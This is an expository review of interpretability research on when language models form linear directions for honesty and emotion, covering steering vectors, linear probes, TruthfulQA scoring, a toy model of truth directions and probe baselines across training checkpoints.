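# Honesty and emotion concepts in language models: what pre-training forms and what alignment tuning changes

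## Base models, instruct models and the question of where concepts come from

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Internally, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that certain directions in the space of those numbers correspond to concepts such as fear, anger or honesty, and that shifting the numbers along one of these directions while the model runs can change the text it produces. They might therefore be able to use these directions to monitor or correct a model. The findings also raise the question of when a model forms these concepts, since training has two stages that differ in length, data and purpose, and a concept could have come from either.

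Dong, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *CONTRANS* that abstract concepts form during pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. They also claimed that a pre-trained model holds these concepts but "does not effectively express" them until their expression is activated by alignment tuning, which trains the model to follow instructions and stated values. These claims come towards the end of the paper, which is mainly about concept transplantation, a technique that takes the direction for a concept from a small model and uses it to change the output of a larger one.

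Dong and colleagues base the formation claim on experiments that add emotion vectors to successive saved copies of one model, and the activation claim on a comparison of honesty vectors from models before and after alignment tuning. But honesty may not form at the same time as fear, and alignment tuning may affect the two concepts differently.

### The two periods of training

Pre-training starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. The model receives text and predicts each next token, and after every batch the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens a little more probable. Repeating this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to respond to a user. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions,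 as if continuing an exam paper.

Alignment tuning turns the base model into an instruct model, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts with good answers, still by predicting the next token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human judgements. For tasks such as mathematics, a program can check the result instead, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

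In recent models, the boundary between pre-training and alignment tuning is less sharp than the terms suggest. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training text, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data, then another 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach it to handle longer texts. They included instruction data and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for later tuning. If a concept became more pronounced in the last few per cent of that training, instruction-like text could be the cause, but a researcher who looked only at the finished base model would attribute it to ordinary text.

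### A concept as a direction

Models of this kind consist of layers stacked one above another. At every layer the model holds, for each token, a hidden state: a list of d numbers, or equivalently a point in d-dimensional space. The 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 (a parameter is one weight) have 32 layers and d = 4,096, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). Each layer takes the hidden state from the layer below, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

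hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + (what layer k computes from hₖ₋₁)

In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's numbers separately. Because every layer adds its result to the hidden state, researchers call it the residual stream, a running sum that passes up through the network and that every later layer can use. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token. A researcher with access to the running model can also add to the sum.

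What to add is the concept vector. Dong and colleagues feed the model N pairs of examples that are alike except in the concept, record the hidden state of the last token in each, and average the differences:

v = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ)

Here pᵢ and nᵢ are the hidden states for the positive and negative examples in pair i. The calculation gives a separate vector for each layer.

Suppose a model had hidden states of only two numbers. Take two questions, and put each to the model once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. At some middle layer the hidden states come out as follows:

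| | Honest instruction (p) | Dishonest instruction (n) | Difference (p − n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (6, 4) | (1, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Question 2 | (5, 9) | (2, 6) | (3, 3) |

The average of the two differences is v = (4, 3). With either instruction, the second number is 5 larger for question 2 than for question 1, so it evidently reflects the question as well as the instruction. Subtracting within each pair removes the question's effect, which is why the examples come in matched pairs. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average of all negatives from the average of all positives, which gives the same result here, (5.5, 6.5) − (1.5, 3.5) = (4, 3).

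Steering adds a multiple of this vector to a hidden state h while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. For the dishonest hidden state from question 2, (2, 6), α = 0.5 gives (2, 6) + 0.5 × (4, 3) = (4, 7.5), which is nearer to the honest examples. A negative α moves the state in the opposite direction. With α = 5, the result is (22, 21), far from any hidden state in the example, and a real model tends to break down in such regions. When Dong and colleagues steered against toxic replies, a large enough α eliminated toxicity but often made the text meaningless, so they used a small validation set to choose a value between 0.3 and 1.5.

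The typical length of a hidden state changes a great deal over pre-training, especially early on. The same α can therefore produce a relatively large change at one checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved during training) and a small one at another. To account for this, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, scale the vector to length 1 and multiply it by a fixed fraction c of the average hidden-state length in the model they steer. In the example, v has length √(4² + 3²) = 5, so its length-1 version is (0.8, 0.6). If hidden states had an average length of 10, c = 0.5 would add 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). At a checkpoint where the average length was 2, the same c would add only (0.8, 0.6).

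A linear probe is a classifier that uses a model's hidden states without changing them. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and classifies the state as honest if the total is above zero. For the four hidden states in the table, a probe could use the weights w = (1, 0) and the constant −3.5. The two honest cases score 2.5 and 1.5, and the two dishonest ones score −2.5 and −1.5. The second weight is zero because the second number depends so much on the question. Classifying all four correctly doesn't show that the probe works on new examples, and this problem grows with dimension. When each hidden state has 4,096 numbers and there are fewer examples than that, a linear classifier can nearly always fit its training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Probes have to be judged on new examples, so Qian and colleagues train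 each one on four-fifths of their examples and report its accuracy on the rest.

To compare two directions researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For the probe's weights (1, 0) and the concept vector (4, 3), it is 4 / (1 × 5) = 0.8. If the same four prompts, run on an earlier checkpoint of the model, had produced the vector u = (0, 2), its cosine with (4, 3) would be 6 / (2 × 5) = 0.6, meaning that the direction had turned by about 53 degrees between the two checkpoints. A cosine of 0.6 is unremarkable in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions the cosines of randomly drawn directions cluster around zero with a standard deviation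 of about 0.016, so even 0.3 is far above what chance would typically produce. However, hidden states in real models are not spread evenly, so unrelated vectors can overlap more than this calculation implies.

Cosine similarity makes sense between checkpoints from one training run, because each is a modified copy of the one before. It can mislead between models that started from different random weights. One model might represent a contrast as (4, 3) and another might represent the same contrast as (−3, 4), and the cosine between these vectors is zero. Transplantation therefore needs a translation step. Dong and colleagues run both models on the same text and fit a matrix that maps one model's hidden states onto the other's.

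### Models with a published history

The formation claim is about timing, so testing it requires checkpoints, or saved copies of one model from several points in its pre-training. Developers routinely save these, if only to recover from faults, but most do not publish them. Without them, researchers must study the finished model or train one from scratch, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues noted in *LLM360* (2023). Testing the activation claim requires only a base model and the instruct model made from it, but even that pair is not always public. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model from Alibaba, has no released base version.

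The experiments on both claims draw mostly on six model families. The oldest is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order, so that differences between them come from size alone. They then trained all eight again on a version of the text without near-duplicates. They saved each model at initialisation, after every 2.1 billion tokens, and at ten further points within the first 512 training steps. The suite now also includes a model with 14 million parameters (*Start Making Sense(s)*, 2025), which Dong and colleagues use too.

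Amber and Crystal come from LLM360, a project that publishes its models' data, code, checkpoints and final weights. For Amber, Liu and colleagues split the training text into 360 equal chunks and released 360 checkpoints, about one every 3.5 billion tokens. They also released AmberChat, tuned with supervised fine-tuning only, and AmberSafe, tuned with supervised fine-tuning on different data and then DPO. A difference between AmberChat and AmberSafe may therefore reflect DPO, the fine-tuning data or both. Crystal, which the LLM360 paper calls CrystalCoder, is a model for both prose and code. In *Crystal*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained it on 345 billion tokens of mostly natural language before switching to a mixture with 63% code.

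The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo-2 and OLMo-3. They are useful for testing the activation claim because they include models from successive stages of training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists these in order as the base model, an SFT model, a DPO model and the final instruct model. A researcher can take the same measurement on each model and see which stage changed it. Apertus, a multilingual model from a Swiss project, uses different data and a different training recipe, and is mainly useful for checking results from OLMo-3.

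| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion (later also 14 million) | 0.3 trillion | 154 per model |
| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360 |
| Crystal | 6.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 136, 143 or 152 |
| OLMo-2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | up to 6 trillion | for the 7-billion model, from 1 billion tokens onwards |
| OLMo-3 | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion, plus later stages | for the 7-billion model, one every 4 billion tokens or so |
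| Apertus | 8 billion (the size in the experiments) | 15 trillion | one every 210 billion tokens or so |

Liu and colleagues count 143 checkpoints for Crystal, while Tao and colleagues give 136 in their abstract and 152 in their introduction. The token figure for OLMo-2 comes from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The date of its first checkpoint comes from *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), which samples ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report the intervals for OLMo-3 and Apertus, which imply somewhat over 1,400 checkpoints for OLMo-3-7B and about 70 for Apertus-8B.

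The spacing of checkpoints limits what we can learn from each family. If a concept forms within the first 20 billion tokens, the earliest Apertus checkpoint, at 210 billion, can only show that it is already there, whereas Pythia, Amber and OLMo-3 could show it forming. Pythia has the most closely spaced early checkpoints, but its whole training run covers fewer tokens than two Apertus intervals. Its smallest models are also poor at nearly everything, so *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) left out those below 410 million parameters when it traced the order in which models acquire skills across the other five families.

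### What "having" a concept can mean

People who say a model has the concept of honesty may be relying on any of four findings, not all of which need be true of the same model.

The least demanding criterion is that the concept is readable, meaning that a linear probe detects it in hidden states from examples unlike its training examples. If a concept is readable at a pre-training checkpoint, the formation claim holds in a minimal sense, since the information was there before any alignment tuning, though the model may not use it. Readability is not always evidence of learning. A network with random weights preserves much of the information about which words it received, so a probe that relies on vocabulary can beat chance on a model that has learned nothing. Pythia's checkpoint at initialisation provides a baseline for this effect. The activation claim requires a concept to be readable in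 the base model, but readability alone does not establish the claim.

Steering tests whether the direction has effects. A concept is steerable if adding its vector changes the output as intended while the text stays coherent. In the worked example, adding (4, 3) raised the probe's score by arithmetic alone. Whether the later layers then produce more honest text depends on the model, so if they do, that is stronger evidence for the formation claim than a probe can give. A checkpoint that responds to its own vector both contains the direction and uses it. If the vector came from a finished model, as in the emotion experiment of Dong and colleagues, success shows that the checkpoint responds to the direction, not that it had formed one itself. They suggest that transplantation shifts a model along a direction it already has. A sceptic can answer that the residual stream leads straight to the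 output, so a vector for fear might raise the probability of the word "fear" with little processing by the layers in between.

A direction can also survive later training. Researchers check this by measuring the cosine similarity between an early vector and a late one, or by steering the late model with the early vector, and the two checks can disagree. The vector (0, 2) from the imagined earlier checkpoint is 53 degrees from the later (4, 3), but adding it still moves a hidden state partly along the later direction, so it might steer reasonably well. The claim that alignment tuning activates a concept formed in pre-training depends on this survival, because it means that the instruct model uses the same direction the base model had. If tuning had built a new direction for honesty and left the old one unused, pre-training could still have formed the concept, but the activation claim would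 be false.

Finally, a model may express the concept unprompted, for example by giving honest answers when nobody has added a vector or told it to be honest. The activation claim is largely a prediction about this behaviour. Expression should be weak in the base model and strong in the instruct model, while the concept is readable and steerable in both. Tuning that made a model express a concept less would not be activation, though it would be evidence that tuning acts on something from pre-training.

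A base model may also express a concept weakly because of the prompt's format. Base models have had little or no training in following instructions, so telling one to be honest may fail even if it has the concept. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had this problem when they extracted vectors from base models, so they replaced the instruction with a description of a fictional character whose story the model could continue. If a base model expressed honesty well in a format like that, alignment tuning would have changed when the model uses the concept, and perhaps little about the concept itself.

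## What honesty and emotion mean in these experiments

Whether honesty is weakly expressed in base models depends on what counts as honesty. Researchers use the word for at least four things: a statement being true, a speaker saying what it believes, a speaker playing the part of an honest person, and a model admitting that it does not know. Emotion is just as ambiguous, since a model can identify a scene as frightening without writing in a frightened tone. A vector or a test may capture one of these meanings and miss the others.

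### Four senses of honesty

When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts this answer as false. But if the model gives the same answer however the question is phrased, and nothing in its hidden states distinguishes this answer from its correct ones, then as far as anyone can tell, it is saying what it believes.

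The answer meets the standard of sincerity but not the standard of truth, which doesn't depend on what the model believes. Lin and colleagues require a claim to be literally true of the real world, so they also reject claims that hold only within a tradition, such as "Libras have friendly personalities". Sincerity is harder to test because it requires finding out what a model believes apart from what it says. "Belief" can only be shorthand here for something measurable, such as an answer that stays the same across many phrasings of the question or one that a probe can detect.

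Playing an honest person is different again, because an honest person can be wrong. A model playing an honest medieval physician should explain illness by the four humours. That explanation fits the role, even though it is false and the model may represent it as false.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, start from a saying of Confucius and define an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits ignorance on the rest. Since they cannot observe directly what a model knows, they infer it from the model's accuracy. In one version they sample several answers to a question and treat it as known if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold. They set k to 1 for a known question and −1 for an unknown one, and they set c to 1 for a correct reply, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". A reply is honest if

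k × c = 1

The model with the knuckle misconception keeps getting the question wrong, so k = −1. Its usual reply has c = 0, so the product is 0 and, under the rule, a sincere mistake counts as a failure of honesty. If the model replied "I don't know", the product would be (−1) × (−1) = 1. The table applies all four standards to three replies that this model might give.

| Reply | True? | Sincere? | Fits an honest person with this belief? | Honest by the rule of Yang and colleagues? |
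|---|---|---|---|---|
| You may develop arthritis | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| I don't know | Counts as truthful | No | No | Yes |
| It does not cause arthritis | Yes | No | No | No |

Lin and colleagues count "I don't know" as truthful because they require only that a reply avoid asserting something false. A model that answered "No comment" to everything would be perfectly truthful by this standard, so they measure informativeness separately. Yang and colleagues penalise excessive caution by measuring how often a tuned model declines questions that it could answer before tuning.

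Alignment tuning does not necessarily improve all four kinds of honesty together. Yang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-Chat models, which had already undergone extensive alignment tuning, could still improve at admitting ignorance. Telling the models in the prompt that they could decline to answer was not enough, so the researchers trained them further. Researchers who report that alignment tuning activates honesty therefore need to specify which kind.

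### What the extraction methods capture

Researchers can obtain an honesty vector by labeling statements true or false and comparing the model's hidden states for the two groups. With statements like "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome", the labels agree with what a competent model has learned, so these examples cannot show whether the vector tracks truth or the model's beliefs. Misconceptions that the model has learned can show this. A vector that tracks truth would group the arthritis sentence with the false statements, while one that tracks belief would group it with the true ones.

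Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe the "truth" that earlier probing work found in pre-trained models as consistency with most examples in the training data. If most training text about cracking knuckles says it causes arthritis, a direction that encodes this kind of truth would mark that claim as true.

Dong and colleagues use a role prompt instead. To make each pair of examples, they put the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" before a question, then replace "honest" with "dishonest" for the second example. Their work belongs to representation engineering, a line of research on finding and changing concepts inside models. The name comes from a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues.

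The experiments record the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered, so there is not yet a statement that could be true or sincere. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the kind of person the model should play, so the vector captures the role. Even the honest prompt asks the model to pretend, so neither prompt shows the model without an assigned role.

Dong and colleagues made a second honesty vector by putting the same two instructions before GPT-4-written facts about the world. This version does contain statements, but the same fact follows both instructions, so its truth cancels out in the subtraction, just as the content of the question did.

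A simpler possibility is that the vector encodes only the word "honest". Dong and colleagues listed the tokens whose probability each vector raised or lowered most. The fear vector raised "terror" and lowered "happiness", but the honesty vector showed no such pattern, and its top tokens were fragments such as "oire" and "uca". This counts against the word-level explanation, but the vector could still contain differences other than honesty. A request to play a dishonest person is unusual, and honest speakers may write more carefully or formally than dishonest ones.

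### TruthfulQA and the MC1 score

Dong and colleagues extract their vector from a role but test it for truthfulness, using TruthfulQA. The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. Lin and colleagues designed the questions to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model assigns high probability to because people often write them. They first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then added 380 similar questions without testing them on the model.

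Because of this design, a model can do worse as it gets better at imitating people. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful within each family that Lin and colleagues tested. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, which suggests that the misconceptions caused the errors, not the style of the questions.

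In the original test, a model writes its own answer and a person judges it. MC1 is a multiple-choice version that needs no human judge. Each question has one true option and several false ones, and *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines the model's choice as the option with the highest log-probability as a completion. To score the options this way, Dong and colleagues append each one to the question separately and compute the probability the model assigns to its tokens, so the model never has to pick from a list. The MC1 score is the percentage of questions on which the true option scores highest.

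Here is how a model might score on the mirror question, with options and numbers invented for illustration:

| Option | Label | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The mirror breaks into pieces | True | −9.1 |
| You will have seven years of bad luck | False | −6.2 |
| You will lose your reflection | False | −12.5 |
| Someone in your family will fall ill | False | −14.0 |

The superstition has the highest log-probability, so the model scores zero on this question. The gap of 2.9 means the model assigns the superstition about 18 times the probability of the true option (e^2.9 ≈ 18). A vector that made the true option ten times as probable would leave the score at zero, but one that made it twenty times as probable would raise the score to one. An MC1 score can therefore hide large changes or magnify small ones. It also depends on the options' length and style. Each additional token lowers an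 option's total log-probability, which favours short options, and a vector that made the model prefer sober phrasing would help wherever the false options sound like folklore.

Random guessing scores about 22% on average, though the chance of guessing correctly depends on the number of options, which varies between questions. *No One Size Fits All* reports four or five options per question, while a post by the benchmark's developers, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, describes one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. Those descriptions would put chance between 17% and 25%.

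None of the six larger base models that Dong and colleagues tested clearly beat that. Their 13-billion-parameter models scored between 17.3% and 19.0%, and their largest, at 65 or 70 billion parameters, scored between 17.4% and 22.1%. With 817 questions, the standard error at chance is about 1.4 percentage points, so a score of 17.4% is roughly three standard errors below chance, too low to be explained by guessing. A model with no relevant knowledge should score near chance, but one that has learned what people commonly say about mirrors and knuckles can score lower, because the benchmark's developers chose questions that people commonly answer wrongly. These scores are therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks a concept of honesty, or even of truth.

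Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) gives MC1 scores of 23.6% for LLaMA-7B and 24.6% for LLaMA-2-7B, while Dong and colleagues report 17.6% and 18.2% for the same models. The gap of about six points probably comes from differences in the prompts or the scoring code. Comparisons within one paper are safer, because the gap is larger than the gain from some alignment methods.

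Many researchers now show a model all the options at once and ask it to choose, which allows test-taking tricks. For example, if two false options paraphrase each other, a model can rule both out without any knowledge of the subject. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each option separately. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* instead introduces a version with only two options, and finds very similar results on the old and new versions. The post also reports that base models score substantially below chat models of similar general ability. The benchmark's developers attribute this gap to later training that gives models a more truthful orientation. The gap fits the activation claim if honesty means giving true answers, but it doesn't show that the chat models became more sincere.

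### Four senses of emotion

A story might have a surgeon calmly tell a patient that she needs an emergency operation. A model that labels the scene "fear" has recognised its emotion. To continue the story well, the model must also represent that the patient is afraid and the surgeon is calm. The tone of the writing can differ from what the characters feel, as when a narrator describes a terrified patient in clinical prose. A model might also report an emotion as its own, by writing "I am afraid" when a user asks how it is. Training can encourage or discourage such reports without changing how well the model recognises fear in a story.

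Dong and colleagues' emotion experiments use short scenarios from Zou and colleagues, sorted into happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Each describes a situation without naming the emotion, such as "You receive an unexpected token of appreciation." A model has to infer the emotion from the event rather than from a word such as "happy", so the objection that a vector only tracks vocabulary applies less to this set than to most.

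Dong and colleagues make the fear vector using 200 fear scenarios as positive examples and scenarios drawn at random from the other five emotions as negative ones. Unlike the honesty pairs, which share a question, these positive and negative examples describe different events. If fear scenarios mention illness or darkness more often than the others do, some of that difference will remain in the vector after averaging.

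After each scenario, the prompt continues, "The emotion of the above scenario is". At the last token the model is about to name an emotion, so the vector mainly captures recognition and readiness to output a particular label. The scenarios also address the reader as "you", so they do not separate a character's emotion from a reader's or a narrator's. Researchers studying emotion vectors in Claude also have to work out whose emotion a vector represents.

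Dong and colleagues also test the vector on recognition. They add the fear vector while the model processes scenarios that do not depict fear, and check whether the model labels them as fear anyway. One measure counts how often the first token the model produces is the target emotion. The other compares only the six emotion words and counts how often the target scores highest. Without steering, both measure how often the model makes this mistake on its own. With steering, a trial counts as a success when the model mislabels the scenario as the target emotion.

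In one example, LLaMA-13B labels the token of appreciation "happiness". When steered with the fear vector, it answers "fear" and then writes a new scenario in which someone panics over terrorism. The vector might have influenced the scenario as well as the label. But the word "fear" was already in the text by then, and that alone might lead a model to write a frightening scenario. Even without steering, the model followed "happiness" with a scenario about an emergency medical procedure.

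### Why predicting text could produce these concepts

According to the usual argument, a model trained only to predict text learns to represent honesty and emotion because knowing about a speaker helps it predict the next word. A character who has just heard footsteps in an empty house is more likely to run than to yawn, so a model that represents her fear will predict the next sentence better. Knowing how reliable a speaker is also helps. A writer who has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely to go on to claim that the Earth is flat.

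Ravfogel and colleagues call the second part of this argument the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Earlier researchers proposed a version based on personas, in which a model infers a speaker's reliability from style, such as the formal prose of Wikipedia or the casual prose of social media posts. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to track truth without stylistic cues.

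The evidence that falsehoods cluster comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. About 2.1% of the events marked as certain were false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the observed rate was 0.09%, about twice as high. This evidence is indirect because labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened. For example, an accurate report that a planned attack never took place would contain an event marked as false.

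The prediction argument supports some senses of honesty and emotion better than others. Tracking which statements are true and which speakers are reliable is often useful. Sincerity matters when a character lies, because the model has to represent both what the character says and what the character believes, but such scenes are rarer than plain assertions. Characters' emotions matter throughout fiction and conversation. The argument gives no comparable reason for a base model to represent honesty or fear as its own, since pre-training text comes from many speakers, none of whom is the model. It also doesn't explain why a concept should be a direction that a linear probe can read.

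### How a small transformer learns to separate true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues study linear directions in a model small enough to analyse completely. They invent a world in which every subject has one correct attribute. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Whether the first pair is true therefore indicates whether the second will be.

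Suppose ρ = 0.8 and there are very many attributes. A model that has memorised every fact but ignores the first pair can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of about 80% every time. A model that checks the first pair can raise this to nearly 100% after a true pair and spread its guesses widely after a false one. The average saving in prediction loss, measured in bits, is the entropy of ρ:

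H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. The incentive to track truth shrinks as falsehoods become rarer, but it stays above zero as long as there are some.

The analysed model has a single attention layer, which averages a contribution from each token so far. After training, "France's capital" contributes the pattern for "Paris" minus its own, and "Paris" contributes the reverse, so the two contributions cancel when both appear. If "Rome" appears instead of "Paris", it contributes the pattern for "Italy's capital" minus its own, which does not cancel the contribution from "France's capital". A false pair therefore leaves a longer vector in the hidden state than a true pair.

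A linear classifier cannot use length alone, because the leftover vector points in a different direction for every false pair. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, comes next and solves this by rescaling each hidden state to a fixed length. Suppose, for simplicity, that every hidden state has a constant component of size 1, that a true pair adds nothing to it, and that a false pair adds four further components of size 1 in different directions. The true state then has length 1 and the false one has length √5 ≈ 2.24. Dividing each state by its length leaves the constant component at 1 for the true pair and reduces it to 0.45 for the false pair, so a linear classifier can separate them with a threshold of 0.7 on that component. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear classifier could separate true from false pairs in this model.

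The same rescaling changes the model's predictions. It divides the signal for "British" by a smaller number after a true pair than after a false one, so the signal is stronger and the model is more confident in the fact it has memorised.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer model, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. The model learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the facts and predicted the memorised attribute almost every time, even after a false pair, when that prediction was usually wrong. For thousands more batches, a linear classifier still could not reliably detect whether the first pair was true. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after about a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after false pairs, so it had begun to use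 the distinction between true and false pairs.

The second phase came later when false examples were rarer, but it still occurred when only one example in a thousand was false. With no false examples, the fully trainable model never developed the direction. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases in more standard small transformers trained on sentences about real facts. However, each model learned only one kind of fact at a time.

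Some of the predictions also hold for Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pre-trained model. The correct answer in a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a vector that pointed from false to true statements tended to raise this probability, even after false sentences. The exact mechanism probably does not carry over, because in Pythia-6.9B Ravfogel and colleagues found a truth signal that built up gradually across many layers, and no evidence that normalisation created it. They present their account as one way a truth direction could form, and leave open whether large models use it.

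The toy world shows that pre-training can produce a linear direction for truth without human labels or alignment tuning, which supports the formation claim for one sense of honesty. A "true" attribute here is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data, so a misconception that appeared often enough would count as true. The toy world provides no evidence about intent, because its data doesn't represent what a speaker believes. A liar and an honestly mistaken speaker could produce the same false pair, and the model would have no information to distinguish them. The false pairs also come from random replacement, whereas a liar chooses a falsehood that someone might believe.

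## When a linear classifier can read the concepts during pre-training

In the small transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, a truth direction appeared thousands of batches after the model had memorised its facts. To find out when one appears in an ordinary language model, researchers train linear probes on its checkpoints and look for the earliest checkpoint where a probe works. Qian and colleagues did this with Amber and found that probes could separate true from false statements early in pre-training. This supports the claim that pre-training forms such concepts only if the probes detected something the model had learned, but later work on OLMo-3 found very high probe scores in a model with random weights.

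### Probes on 360 checkpoints of Amber

Qian and colleagues chose five datasets to represent different aspects of trustworthiness. Each has two classes of sentence in nearly equal numbers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

| Aspect | Source of the sentences | What the probe has to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | TruthfulQA questions joined to their candidate answers | Correct and incorrect answers |
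| Toxicity | ToxiGen | Toxic and benign statements about minority groups |
| Privacy | ConfAIde, extended with examples written by GPT-4 | Uses of information that do and don't violate privacy |
| Fairness | StereoSet | Stereotypical and other statements |
| Robustness | SST-2 | Original sentences and copies with some letters switched between upper and lower case |

They recorded the last token's hidden state for every sentence at all 32 layers of all 360 checkpoints, then trained a separate probe for each layer of each checkpoint, for a total of 11,520 probes per dataset.

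In all five datasets, accuracy rises at the start of pre-training and then fluctuates for the rest of it. It is highest in the middle of the network, at around layer 18. Qian and colleagues publish the accuracies only as curves. They repeated the experiment on the first 60 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, and again found that the middle layers separated the classes after an early period of training.

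A probe's success before any alignment tuning does not establish that pre-training forms a concept of truth, because a probe learns from labels and will use any property that differs between the two classes. On TruthfulQA, a probe could do well by classifying any statement that sounds like folklore as false. In the robustness dataset, random capitals break words into unusual tokens, so a probe that detects unusual tokens will separate the classes without any concept of robustness.

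None of the five datasets is about emotion. SST-2 contains film-review sentences labelled for sentiment, but here the probes only had to tell clean sentences from altered ones.

A linear probe misses information that a flat boundary can't separate, so Qian and colleagues also used a more general measure of dependence. For each layer, they estimated how strongly its hidden states depend on the labels and on the first layer's hidden states, which stand in for the input. Both dependences rise during a short first phase, which they call fitting. In a much longer second phase, compression, dependence on the input falls while dependence on the labels keeps rising. They interpret this as the model discarding irrelevant detail and keeping what bears on truthfulness and the other properties. If they are right, the representation of truth kept improving after probe accuracy levelled off. However, their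 estimate is based on distances between hidden states, so a change in the overall scale of those states could also affect it.

The fitting phase was not visible in the published checkpoints, because dependence on the input was already falling by the first one. To see the earlier rise, Qian and colleagues restarted training from random weights and saved checkpoints more often. They used these checkpoints to measure dependence, but they do not report an untrained model's probe accuracy as a baseline.

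### High scores from random weights

Maruyama and Pace included that baseline in a 2026 report, which traced harmfulness through 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, from step 0 to the final instruct model. They took harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The harmful prompts fell into seven subcategories, including violence, hate speech and privacy violation. For each subcategory, they computed a concept vector at layer 15 and scored new prompts by how far they lay along it.

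They measure success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 5, 4 and 2, and three harmless ones score 3, 1 and 0. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A direction with no relevant information would give 0.5.

On new prompts from the same two datasets, the AUROC was already roughly 0.9, near its ceiling, around initialisation. The model had learned nothing by then, so the direction cannot have represented harmfulness. It probably reflected vocabulary, because even an untrained network gives each token a fixed random vector. If "weapon" and "steal" occur mainly in the harmful prompts, their vectors will shift that group's average hidden state, and the hidden states of new prompts with the same words will shift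 in the same direction.

Maruyama and Pace tested this explanation by asking a language model to paraphrase the test prompts. The directions still came from the original training prompts. Early scores fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8 in some subcategories, so shared vocabulary had accounted for part of the result. In violence and privacy, though, scores stayed near the maximum even at initialisation, so the paraphrasing had evidently left some other cue in place.

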